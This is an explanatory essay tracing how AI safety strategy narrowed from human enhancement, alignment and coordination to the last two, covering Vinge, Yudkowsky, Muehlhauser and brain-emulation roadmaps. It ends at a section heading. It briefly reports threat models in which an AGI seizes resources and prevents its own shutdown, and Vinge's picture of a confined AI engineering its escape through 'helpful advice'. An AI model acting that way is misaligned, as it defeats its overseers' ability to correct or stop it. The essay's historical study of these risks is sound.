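# How AI safety strategy narrowed from three paths to two

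## The three paths

AI safety strategy is the study of how to prepare for AI more capable than humans so that the outcome is good. A small community of researchers and writers has worked on it since the 1990s. Until about 2014, their proposals fell roughly into three groups. The first was to make people smarter first, through biology or by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave the hardest problems to those smarter people. The second was to solve the technical problem of building an AI with the right goals. The third was for governments and developers to slow AI development down or control who does it.

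Most published plans now contain only the last two paths. *Managing AI Risks* (Dragan, Torr and colleagues, 2023), a statement of urgent priorities from a group of well-known scientists, names technical research and governance. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the programme page of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, lists technical safety research, governance and policy, capacity building, and projects that matter most if advanced AI comes soon. It lists neither human enhancement nor brain emulation. Luke Muehlhauser, one of the programme's leaders, ran a research institute in Berkeley in 2013. That year he published a list of the best options available, and two of its six named items were smarter humans and emulated brains. The puzzle is why options that were listed together in 2013 are now treated so differently.

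The community was fairly well defined. Wei Dai (2011), in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, defined "we" as the "SIAI/FHI/LW/Singularitarian community". SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Muehlhauser ran. FHI was the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. LW is LessWrong, the website where much of the argument took place. "Singularitarian" comes from the singularity, an older name for the point at which machine intelligence passes ours. Effective altruist funders, who try to do as much good as they can per dollar, and staff at AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined later.

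### AGI and the case for worry

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, unlike a narrow system that can only play chess well. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the field's ideas just as the period of three paths was ending, and cited many researchers who expected AGI within twenty to a hundred years. The field calls a person's probability distribution over the date AGI will arrive their timelines.

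Their survey describes two routes to catastrophe. On the slow route, AGIs do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, and society hands them more and more decisions until nobody can take the decisions back. The fast route is a sudden jump in the number or ability of AGIs, which could happen in three ways. First, computers might already be so powerful when the software arrives that someone could run thousands or millions of copies at once. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and the best supercomputer of late 2012 managed about 10<sup>16</sup>, though the units are not strictly comparable. Second, AGIs might design faster chips, run on them, and design the next generation sooner. Third, an AGI might write a smarter AGI, which writes a smarter one still, in an "intelligence explosion".

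Partial automation could also hide how close such a jump was, because most of the acceleration comes as the last of the work is automated. If machines do half the research instantly, the whole goes at most twice as fast. If they do 99 percent of it instantly, the whole can go a hundred times as fast.

An AGI could do this harm without being malevolent. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable AGI with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown. People get hurt because they are in the way. Writing human values into the goal is also hard. An AGI told to satisfy human preferences might alter people's brains so that they prefer whatever is easiest to supply. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that making only some AGIs safe isn't enough, a point they call frequently forgotten. Nearly all AGIs must be safe, or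 something must stop the rest from doing much damage.

People were less sure of all this than their reputation suggests, and their confidence varied. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), which introduced a series of LessWrong posts on strategy, a researcher at FHI recalled that his colleagues had given each step (AI this century, then a rapid takeoff, then disaster) a probability somewhere between 20 and 80 percent. He thought the combined probability was 10 or 20 percent. His own view was closer to that of the Singularity Institute, which was more worried.

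### What each path proposed

The enhancement path groups two different technologies because people wanted both for the same purpose, which was to have better problem solvers before superhuman AI. Human intelligence amplification (HIA, or IA in older texts) means raising people's cognitive ability well above today's range by genetics, drugs, brain interfaces or any other means that works. Its genetic branch is part of reprogenetics, which lets parents make genomic choices for future children by selecting or editing embryos, eggs or sperm. Whole brain emulation (WBE), or uploading, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer.

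In the problem-solver version, the smarter people need to be ahead only until somebody has worked out how to build AGI safely. A much more ambitious hope is that humans might keep up with AGIs indefinitely by uploading themselves or merging with machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy put both ideas under "enhance human capabilities". Hans Moravec, the roboticist who proposed uploading as a way to keep pace, thought that uploads would have to become radically non-human to stay competitive.

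An uploaded research team is the most extreme case. A fast enough computer could run the team faster than any biological brain, and the operators could copy the team. At a hundred times human speed, for example, it would do a century's thinking in a year. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that such a team, if it came early enough, might not have to trade safety for speed, but that it would hold tremendous power and would need to be trustworthy.

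Biological enhancement doesn't allow copying or that kind of speed-up. But as Joe Carlsmith points out in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), enhancement and emulation both produce minds with human motivations by default, whereas an AI's makers have to put the motivations in. Emulation research carries the risk that it might teach engineers enough to build neuromorphic AI, which copies partly understood brain mechanisms without emulating any particular person, and so doesn't come with any particular person's values. Participants in a 2011 workshop were already asking whether uploads could be developed safely, without this risk.

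Alignment, the second path, means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Texts from before about 2014 use the term Friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the central thinker at MIRI, used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) for a benevolent AI that he tried to design. He later distinguished technical failure, where the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does, from philosophical failure, where the code does what they think it does but they wanted the wrong thing.

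Coordination covers the agreements, laws, norms and pauses that control who builds advanced AI, how and when. By 2014, people had proposed review boards like those that oversee medical research, and a treaty that would oblige states to regulate or suspend a line of work once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern. But the strategy was little developed. Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation without knowing what kind, and they dismissed abandoning AGI outright as unviable because no society had permanently given up so general a technology. Doubts about slowing AI persisted, and in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace still had to suppose "tentatively" that the topic was worth thinking about. She also addressed the objection that a slowdown would mostly restrain the careful companies and hand the lead to reckless ones.

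MIRI's governance team went much further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The team compared several courses the world might take and judged the risk unacceptable on all but one, in which countries build the means to switch off dangerous AI development and then halt it.

### How the paths depend on one another

Carlsmith has a simple model that helps here. Every AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. Write *C*(*t*) for the frontier at time *t* and *S*(*t*) for the upper end of the safety range. The developer stays out of trouble as long as

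*C*(*t*) ≤ *S*(*t*).

Alignment research raises *S*, and coordination slows the growth of *C*. Enhancement works indirectly, by improving the people who do the work so that *S* rises faster once they have started. Carlsmith has a further factor, risk evaluation, the ability to tell where *S* and *C* are.

That last clause is important because whether enhancement helps depends on when it arrives. Suppose that without enhancement *C* would overtake *S* in year *A*, and that enhanced researchers begin useful work in year *E*. If *E* comes well before *A*, enhancement may help on its own. If *E* comes after *A*, enhancement doesn't help unless coordination delays *A* by more than *E* − *A* years. A child born from a selected embryo needs about two decades to grow up and learn the field, so for that method *E* is late even if the technology is ready tomorrow. Much of the dispute about enhancement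 is therefore about whether enhanced humans, emulations or AGI will come first.

Wei Dai's 2011 essay combines the paths in this way. He proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, while trying to delay all significant AI work until they had grown up. He reasoned that building a Friendly AI and building an unfriendly one each require some minimum intelligence, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if the two minimums were equal. Humans seemed to him just barely above the minimum for an unfriendly AI. He also thought that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident first rises and then falls with the builders' ability, because people of low ability can't build one at all and very able people avoid the mistake. He suspected that we are in the dangerous range between them.

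This was explicitly an intuition. An obvious worry is that smarter people are better at AI research generally, so enhancement could raise *C* along with *S*. One commenter on the essay observed that getting such people to work on reducing the risk is itself an alignment problem.

Coordination depends in turn on other work, because a pause is only as useful as what people do with it. A critic in Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* complained that advocates of slowing down cannot explain why slower would mean wiser, with the "sole exception" of Yudkowsky, who would wait for breakthroughs in human enhancement. That seems too harsh, since alignment research also takes time, and Carlsmith rests the basic case for restraint on this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Still, the complaint identifies a gap. The first plan in *Plan 1 and Plan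 2*, a recent post that reduces the debate to two options, is an international halt to the race, followed by a better trajectory on which humanity later builds aligned superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds). That plan still needs people to do the later work.

The leaders of MIRI would give alignment research to enhanced humans. Carlsmith puts more weight on automated alignment research, in which AI systems work out how to make later ones safe, because he finds human researchers "too scarce and slow". Wei Dai also thought human researchers inadequate, but because they lacked ability. The work that enhanced humans were supposed to do still needs doing, and AI systems are now another candidate to do it.

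### Muehlhauser's list of 2013

Muehlhauser wrote his list in September 2013, in the same LessWrong series. He asked readers to imagine a world before AGI that was bound to settle, probably within a couple of centuries, into one of four stable states: Friendly AI, unfriendly AI, extinction from some other cause, or a global government strong enough to prevent AGI. For someone who wanted Friendly AI, he gave the following "best current options".

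| Option | Muehlhauser's examples | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the technical problems of Friendly AI directly | MIRI's work, some of FHI's | Alignment |
| Do strategy research, to find better options or better versions of these | FHI's work, some of MIRI's | None in particular |
| Speed up intelligence amplification, so that smarter humans can tackle Friendly AI | Cognitive genomics, the search for genes that affect intelligence | Enhancement (HIA) |
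| Get faithful emulations before AGI, without first enabling dangerous neuromorphic AGI | The work of the researcher David Dalrymple, with a question mark | Enhancement (WBE) |
| Improve political and scientific institutions, so that the world handles AGI more wisely | Prediction markets | Coordination, loosely |
| Build capacity | Growth of the rationality, existential-risk and effective altruism communities | None in particular |

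The technical problems in the first row included keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself and finding decision procedures that can handle counterfactuals and uncertainty about logical facts. A third problem, indirect normativity, was to give the AI a method for finding out what to value instead of a finished list of values.

Two of the six options are enhancement, more than either of the other paths gets. Muehlhauser nevertheless leaned against amplification, mainly because he feared that faster scientific progress in general would be bad for safety. The lack of coordination stands out more. One of the four end states is a government that prevents AGI, but none of the options is to work towards an agreement to delay it. The closest is better institutions, such as prediction markets, which are very different from a treaty.

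Strategy research and capacity building don't fit the three paths, and forcing them in would be a mistake, because the division is a reconstruction that no organisation adopted as a plan. Writers at the time divided the subject in different ways. Sotala and Yampolskiy also had three categories, but theirs were action by society, external constraints on an AGI, and internal constraints in its design, with enhancement as one of several societal proposals. *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, another LessWrong post of the period, lists seven things that critics thought the Singularity Institute should do instead of forming a team to build Friendly AI, including uploading, amplification, better laws, computer security, and ceasing to worry about the singularity at all. Its point was that few of the critics agreed with one another. The only advantage of dividing the subject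 into these three paths is that it makes their very different outcomes easier to see than a finer or different division would.

### What counts as dropping a path

A path has been fully dropped when no organisation exists to pursue it, no funder makes grants for it, nobody works on it as a job, and published plans no longer mention it. A path can meet some of these conditions without meeting them all. An idea may still appear in essays years after anyone was last paid to work on it, which is roughly the position of enhancement in Carlsmith's essay, where it is one possible "waystation" among many.

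The purpose of the work also matters. A company that screens embryos for prospective parents may well bring enhancement closer, and a laboratory that maps a mouse's brain to understand disease may well bring emulation closer, but neither is evidence that anyone concerned about AI is pursuing that path. If such work is going well, people worried about AI might reasonably leave it alone because it doesn't need them.

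Published plans are the easiest of these signs to check and probably the easiest to misread. In 2026 EA Funds, which runs grantmaking funds for effective altruist donors, announced a Transformative AI Fund mainly for technical safety and governance. The fund is also open to a few grants on topics such as the possible sentience of digital minds. Its list does not include enhancement, which is more telling than it would be if the list were narrow. But the fund takes applications from anyone and expects some of its best grants to go to ideas it would not have thought to ask for, so the omission does not mean it would refuse to fund enhancement.

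Enhancement had few staff and little money in 2013, so it could not lose much of either. Muehlhauser's example for emulation was one researcher, with a question mark after his work, and his example for amplification was a field of genetics that did not exist for the sake of AI safety. The change to look for may be enhancement's failure to grow while the other two paths did, more than any withdrawal from it.

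## 1993 to 2008: Smarter humans as the alternative to AI

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, described several routes to superhuman intelligence at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because AI enthusiasts had already been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, he also gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

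Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. The first three depend largely on hardware, which Vinge knew might fall short. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. In that case, Vinge thought, the singularity might never come.

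Vinge didn't think anyone could prevent the Singularity if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures somebody else develops it first. He was nearly as pessimistic about control. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. In a year, the jailers would do only as much thinking as the prisoner does in about half a minute, and within a few years the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to result in escape. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

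So Vinge had ruled out coordination and the versions of alignment he knew of. He thought people could still influence how the process started, and he proposed intelligence amplification as a way to do that.

### What Vinge meant by amplification

He thought amplification was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. In humans, he argued, the hardest development problems are already solved, and building on what we have ought to be easier than first working out what we are and then building all of that into a machine. Amplification was also already happening, mostly without its developers noticing. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He wanted researchers to see that work on networks and interfaces, which looked mundane, was as profound as AI and potentially as wild.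 He did not want AI research to lose money or attention.

Most of his proposals were computer science projects. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, designing software to make groups of people more effective than their members, and using the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. His more radical proposals involved direct links to the brain. Even a link of 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second. Adding a new fast channel to the brain would be much harder unless the electrodes were present while the brain was forming, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos. He said almost nothing about genetics, which later became central to the subject.

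Vinge had hoped that this survey would turn up some clearly safer approaches, since amplification lets people take part in the change themselves, but he ended up sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might add to our options. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also worried that evolution has taught us to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one that started from "fang and talon".

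Vinge's amplified humans are themselves the superhuman intelligence, and in his best case humans become their own successors. Only later plans treated amplified humans as problem solvers. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* still listed amplification as one of several possible paths, alongside AI, an Internet that comes alive, and very successful distributed systems.

### The Singularity Institute

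Eliezer Yudkowsky believed that superhuman intelligence would come before human uploads. In March 1999, someone on an email list asked him why people were so worried about a human upload. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *>H: Upgrading* that they weren't, because "human uploading will take a transhuman". He meant that moving a mind from neurons to a different architecture would require something already smarter than us. On that view, uploads would come too late to help with the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

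The Singularity Institute, founded the following year, set out to build a self-improving AI quickly. It gave some attention to safety, and the Friendly AI design that Yudkowsky published in 2001 included an analysis of how AI and human psychology would differ. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls looking back in late 2002 at the AI proposals he had made in 1997. He also describes persuading another would-be AGI builder to take Friendly AI into account, after which that builder lamented that he had almost destroyed the world through carelessness. From about 2003, alignment was the main problem the Institute worked on. By 2010, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

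The Institute still planned to build the first safe AI itself, which seems like a strange ambition for a small nonprofit.

### Why one group might have to do it

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a draft that Oxford University Press published in 2008 as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had searched for earlier research on the subject and found no major work to cite.

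He sorted strategies by how many people have to go along with them. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, so one defector or a small group can wreck it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the states in the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task. He thought people keep proposing unanimous strategies although they never work, and that majoritarian ones sometimes work, given decades, a great deal of luck and the lifelong work of more than one person. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for a local strategy, though hard, was vastly easier than changing world politics.

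Which kind of strategy could work for AI depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do.

| Strategy | What has to be true of AI |
|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI can't do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority |
| Local, easy version | The first AI can't do catastrophic damage by itself, and even one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones |
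| Local, hard version | The first AI past some key threshold can exterminate humanity if it is unfriendly, and can prevent that outcome if it is Friendly |
| Unanimous | A single AI can destroy humanity whatever the Friendly AIs do, and no AI is powerful enough to stop people from building more |

In the last case, Yudkowsky thought we were doomed, because a catastrophe that remains possible will eventually happen.

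He planned for the hard local case, in which everything turns on whoever gets there first. One possible threshold comes from self-improvement. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to *k* further improvements. A single improvement then produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + *k*<sup>3</sup> + …

If *k* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.9994, for example, the AI makes about 1,700 improvements and stops, while with *k* = 1.0006 the sum has no limit. A very small difference in *k* can therefore determine whether an AI stops improving or keeps going. Another threshold might be fast manufacturing. An AI that develops nanotechnology six hours before its rival could use that time to shut the rival down. Yudkowsky's precedent was humans, who were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees but ended up with all the technology.

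He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but the plan didn't depend entirely on them. An AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden jump should also stay Friendly through a slow climb, while a design that assumes a slow climb might fail completely in a jump. If no jump came, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly.

He wanted a small local effort. He thought researchers should start training full-time well before they were needed, because people take about ten years to become really good at anything difficult. He also wanted Friendly AI to have considerably more money than it did, but not too much. He expected that if a big foundation offered a fortune, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant without becoming interested in the problem.

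All this was bad for coordination. Slowing a dangerous technology is difficult because most people have to cooperate, and halting it usually requires everyone to cooperate, which is impossible. Yudkowsky considered laws that would require researchers to publish their Friendliness strategies or penalise them if their AIs did damage. But such laws aim to make most AIs safe, which is enough only if a single bad AI can't cause a global catastrophe. He argued that whether one can is, like the speed of light, a fact we don't get to choose.

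*Book review* (2008), on the blog Bayesian Investor, called this probably the most important chapter in the volume, but found some of its claims about how fast an AI could take over implausible. It argued that the speed hardly matters, because the argument only requires that a first-mover advantage be important. That seems right about the case for making the first AI safe, but speed matters more to the case against coordination, because governments would have time to notice and react if a lead took years to become decisive. The number of possible builders matters too, since an agreement among a handful of organisations that can afford the hardware is different from one among everyone with a computer. MIRI's governance team now recommends an international halt, which would have counted as impossible under Yudkowsky's 2006 scheme.

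### Could smarter humans come first?

Yudkowsky shared Vinge's premise that humanity will not go on for millions of years without some mind exceeding the present upper limit on intelligence. On this view, there will be a first encounter with smarter-than-human intelligence, and if we survive it, we can ask smarter minds to help with whatever comes next. Yudkowsky then considered whether we might choose to have that first encounter with improved humans rather than AI.

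He used an extreme proposal as his example. Before anyone developed AI, scientists would scan individual people into computers, neuron by neuron, and then slowly upgrade them until they were superintelligent. He asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid getting attached to an option that didn't exist. He argued that AI would come first.

1. The computer has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information, accurately enough that small systematic errors don't add up to a different mind. This takes far more computing power than the brain itself contains.
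2. The likeliest way to get such a detailed scan is molecular nanotechnology, which could probably also make a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains together.
3. For some years before scans are good enough to run, they will be good enough to show neural circuits at work in great detail. Researchers will have been doing their best to understand them.
4. Upgrading the upload requires more than copying. One has to know what the brain's high-level functions are and how they contribute to intelligence.
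5. Natural selection didn't make the brain easy to modify. Its parts work within narrow limits, and merely changing the balance of neurotransmitters can bring on serious mental disorders. The upgraded person has to stay sane.

By the time all this is possible, the world will have far more computing power than it needs to build an AI, and probably much better cognitive science too, so someone will already have built one.

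Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the first step. Suppose that an AI designed for the hardware needs about as much computing power as the brain, that an emulation needs a thousand times more, and that computing power at a given price doubles every eighteen months. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the hardware for AI becomes affordable about fifteen years before the hardware for emulation. But an AI also needs a design, whereas the attraction of emulation is that one might copy a brain without understanding it. Steps 3 and 4 address this objection.

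They only partly meet it. Step 4 applies to an upload that somebody wants to make smarter, but not to a team of able researchers who are just copied and run fast, and step 5 applies much less to such a team. Step 2 is also weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote that ordinary progress in electron microscopy or optical imaging might be enough to scan a brain, and planners of emulation went on to study that technical route. Neither point weakens steps 1 and 3, which together make a respectable case that emulation would come late.

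Yudkowsky summarized his argument with an analogy. Building a Boeing 747 from scratch is hard, but he doubted it would be easier to start with a living bird and enlarge it in small steps until it was as big and as fast as a 747, without killing or hurting it on the way. Starting from something that already flies would not remove the need for a theory of flight. Vinge thought that starting from humans was easier because the hard problems were already solved there, whereas Yudkowsky thought that nobody could build on the solution without understanding it. Which argument applies depends on how much enhancement one wants, since making a bird fly slightly better than other birds is a much more modest project than making it match a 747.

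He also argued against the modest project. Parts of the technology for uploading would let people add neurons to living brains, or connect brains to computers or to each other, but they would also let people build AI. He thought small gains, such as raising an average person to an IQ of 140, would achieve little compared with raising a Nobel Prize winner beyond human intelligence. If a method couldn't produce a mind smarter than any human, he asked, why not spend the same effort finding an extremely smart person to work on the problem?

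This question is only about the best single mind, but the number of very able people also matters. Wei Dai later proposed producing many people as able as John von Neumann. That would increase the number of people near the upper limit of ability without raising the limit, and searching harder could not find a thousand people that able.

### Would it be safer, and should one wait for it?

Yudkowsky was more even-handed about which path was more desirable. He granted that a kind human already has the values that a Friendly AI needs. But he warned that the further a brain is altered from its natural design, the greater the danger of insanity, and that an evil augmented human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. An AI's designers could at least build in several layers of precaution and large safety margins, whereas the human brain evolved without either.

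He had considered both fields at the start of his career and chosen AI, mainly because he didn't expect enhancement beyond the human range to arrive in time to matter. He thought that biology would be slow, that regulators might not approve the experiments, and that even geniuses take years to learn their field.

His firmest conclusion was that nobody should deliberately leave Friendly AI alone in the hope that augmented humans would do it better, which stops short of rejecting enhancement itself. He reasoned that waiting could be fatal if AI is easier than enhancement, while working on Friendly AI in the meantime does no harm if AI is much harder. Deliberately waiting could help only in what he called a relatively small region of possibility. He didn't describe this region, but presumably it resembles the dangerous range of ability in which Wei Dai later placed us, with the added condition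 that better researchers will be available soon.

Yudkowsky still thought that successful enhancement would make Friendly AI easier, and that anyone who wanted augmented humans to arrive before AI should work hard to speed up the technology. He classified this as a local strategy, the kind he considered most plausible, because it requires money and talent but hardly anyone's permission except the regulators'. However, he expected AI to arrive first, and he doubted that anyone had enough influence to reverse that order if AI was naturally easier. He also thought that extra computing power, which emulation would need in huge amounts, made things worse because it lowers the skill required to build an AI without helping anyone make it Friendly.

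He also wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than human augmentation. He thought there might be a method of augmentation that was easier and safer than AI and also powerful enough to make a difference. "If so, I may switch jobs," he wrote. He didn't switch, but *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, in the online companion to his later book with Nate Soares, states flatly that "humanity should be augmenting humans".

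## 2008 to 2014: Plans to emulate brains before building AI

In 2008, the year Yudkowsky's chapter came out, the Future of Humanity Institute published a plan for brain emulation, the technology he expected to come too late. For *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew on a two-day workshop in Oxford the year before, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology had discussed what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer. They called the result a first draft of a roadmap. They gave scientific, economic, philosophical and personal reasons for their interest (an emulation could serve as a backup copy of somebody). They didn't list AI safety as a reason, but people at the Singularity Institute argued for emulation on those grounds over the next few years.

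### How emulation would work

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a brain from simulating one. Write *x*(*t*) for the state of the brain at time *t*, *I* for its input and *O* for its output. The brain then follows some rules *f* and *g*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

A program with its own states and rules *F* and *G* simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is also the same as the brain's rule *f* when the program's states are matched one to one with the brain's. The brain is probably chaotic, so no program could track it exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the program's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise and that the copy do something the original might have done.

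The distinction matters for safety because a program that merely reproduces a kind person's known answers might do anything in a situation nobody has tested. An emulation should respond to that situation as the person would, since the same process produces its behaviour.

Brain emulation doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain produces intelligence. The builders need a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. In Yudkowsky's analogy, they would copy the bird without trying to enlarge it. But there has to be some level of detail below which the builders can ignore what happens. For example, one can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents. Emulation is infeasible if the brain is instead like a turbulent fluid, which has no such level.

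The work has three stages:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve the brain chemically, slice it and photograph the slices under electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Electron microscopy was the only method that fine, but it reveals little about the tissue's chemical state.
2. **Interpret.** Software corrects distortions, fills in lost data, traces each cell from slice to slice and finds the connections. It also has to classify the cells and estimate from their appearance how they respond to signals.
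3. **Simulate.** A computer runs the resulting model, together with a simulated body and surroundings. The surroundings are cheap, since convincing all the senses takes perhaps several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain needs.

Interpretation looks like the weak point, because in 2008 biologists still lacked detailed measurements of how neurons behave electrically even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 of them, all mapped by 1986. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to start with such simple animals and move on to mice, larger mammals and finally people. Researchers could train an animal before scanning it and then check whether the copy remembered its training.

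### How much computing power it would take

The answer depends almost entirely on how much detail the software must include. The roadmap has eleven levels of detail. The years in the table are the earliest in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power to run a human emulation in real time. The first year is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the second on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

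| Level | What the software represents | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level mental functions, as in classic AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 0.00003 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | The firing of individual neurons | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 or 2042 |
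| 5 | Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | The above, with metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7 | The above, with proteins and gene expression | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2048 or 2093 |
| 8 | The above, with the states of protein complexes | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2052 or 2100 |
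| 9 | The above, with the position of complexes in the cell | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 2063 or 2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 or 2201 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The processing figures come from multiplication. At level 5, for example, a brain has about 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, each needing about 10<sup>3</sup> operations per step, and the model takes 10<sup>4</sup> steps per second, for a total of 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about the cruder levels, and two thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

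A project with a billion dollars instead of a million could start 11 to 19 years sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century. That forecast is mainly about computers. Progress on the brain itself has been slower, and Saad (2025) still calls it modest compared with progress in AI.

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed scanning brains with improved versions of existing microscopes, not the molecular nanotechnology Yudkowsky had thought likely. But their figures support his point about computing power, since a level 5 emulation would need 100,000 times Sotala and Yampolskiy's highest estimate of the brain's capacity. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power would take about five years, so the hardware for such an emulation would come about 25 years after hardware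 that matches the brain. Emulation could arrive before AI only if, throughout those years, researchers still lacked an idea needed to build AI.

That hope had some basis in 2008. Emulation had a well-defined goal, and people could measure how far away it was, but nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

### Why emulations might make AI safer

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute worked on the safety case for emulation. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reported an informal poll of participants in a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI.

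Nobody in this debate expected emulations to replace AI permanently. If human researchers can design an AGI, emulated researchers can design one faster. Supporters of emulation hoped that a world with emulations would handle the design of AGI better than ours would.

One reason was that we know a lot about people. The builders could choose whom to scan, and could design institutions for emulations years before the technology existed, which is hard to do for an AI whose nature is still unknown. They could also test an emulated person repeatedly from the same saved state, then give copies of that person carefully limited jobs. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on the same joint work, Salamon illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates can always be watched. She was aware that the picture was dystopian.

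Another reason was speed. A team that is *L* years ahead of its nearest rival, and whose emulations run *s* times as fast as a human brain, has

*L* × *s*

years of thinking time before the rival catches up. Salamon's example was the atomic bomb, where she put the American lead at four years. At a thousand times human speed, four years becomes four thousand. Bostrom later used a lead of six months and a speed-up of 100,000, which gives fifty thousand years.

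Speed might also change the kind of AI that people build. As computers get faster, biological programmers can rely more on brute force and less on understanding. Salamon quoted Yudkowsky's joke that, under a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so the computers would not seem to them to get faster. They could do more thinking per unit of computing power, which would let them work out the theory first. Large numbers of fast emulations would also find it easier to monitor the AIs they built.

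These advantages are big if alignment is mostly a matter of thinking, but they shrink if it needs experiments, because from the emulations' point of view a laboratory or a large computation slows down by the same factor *s*. Careful researchers would also need a real lead over reckless ones. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion of a workshop that followed the 2011 Summit, one commenter objected that researchers racing to build an unsafe AGI would get the extra time as well, unless the careful researchers somehow got hold of most of the emulations. Another replied that whoever dominated emulation would have no strong reason to hurry on to AGI, since it would give them little that they didn't already have. The first commenter answered that people might do it anyway, out of "natural stupidity".

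### The leak into neuromorphic AI

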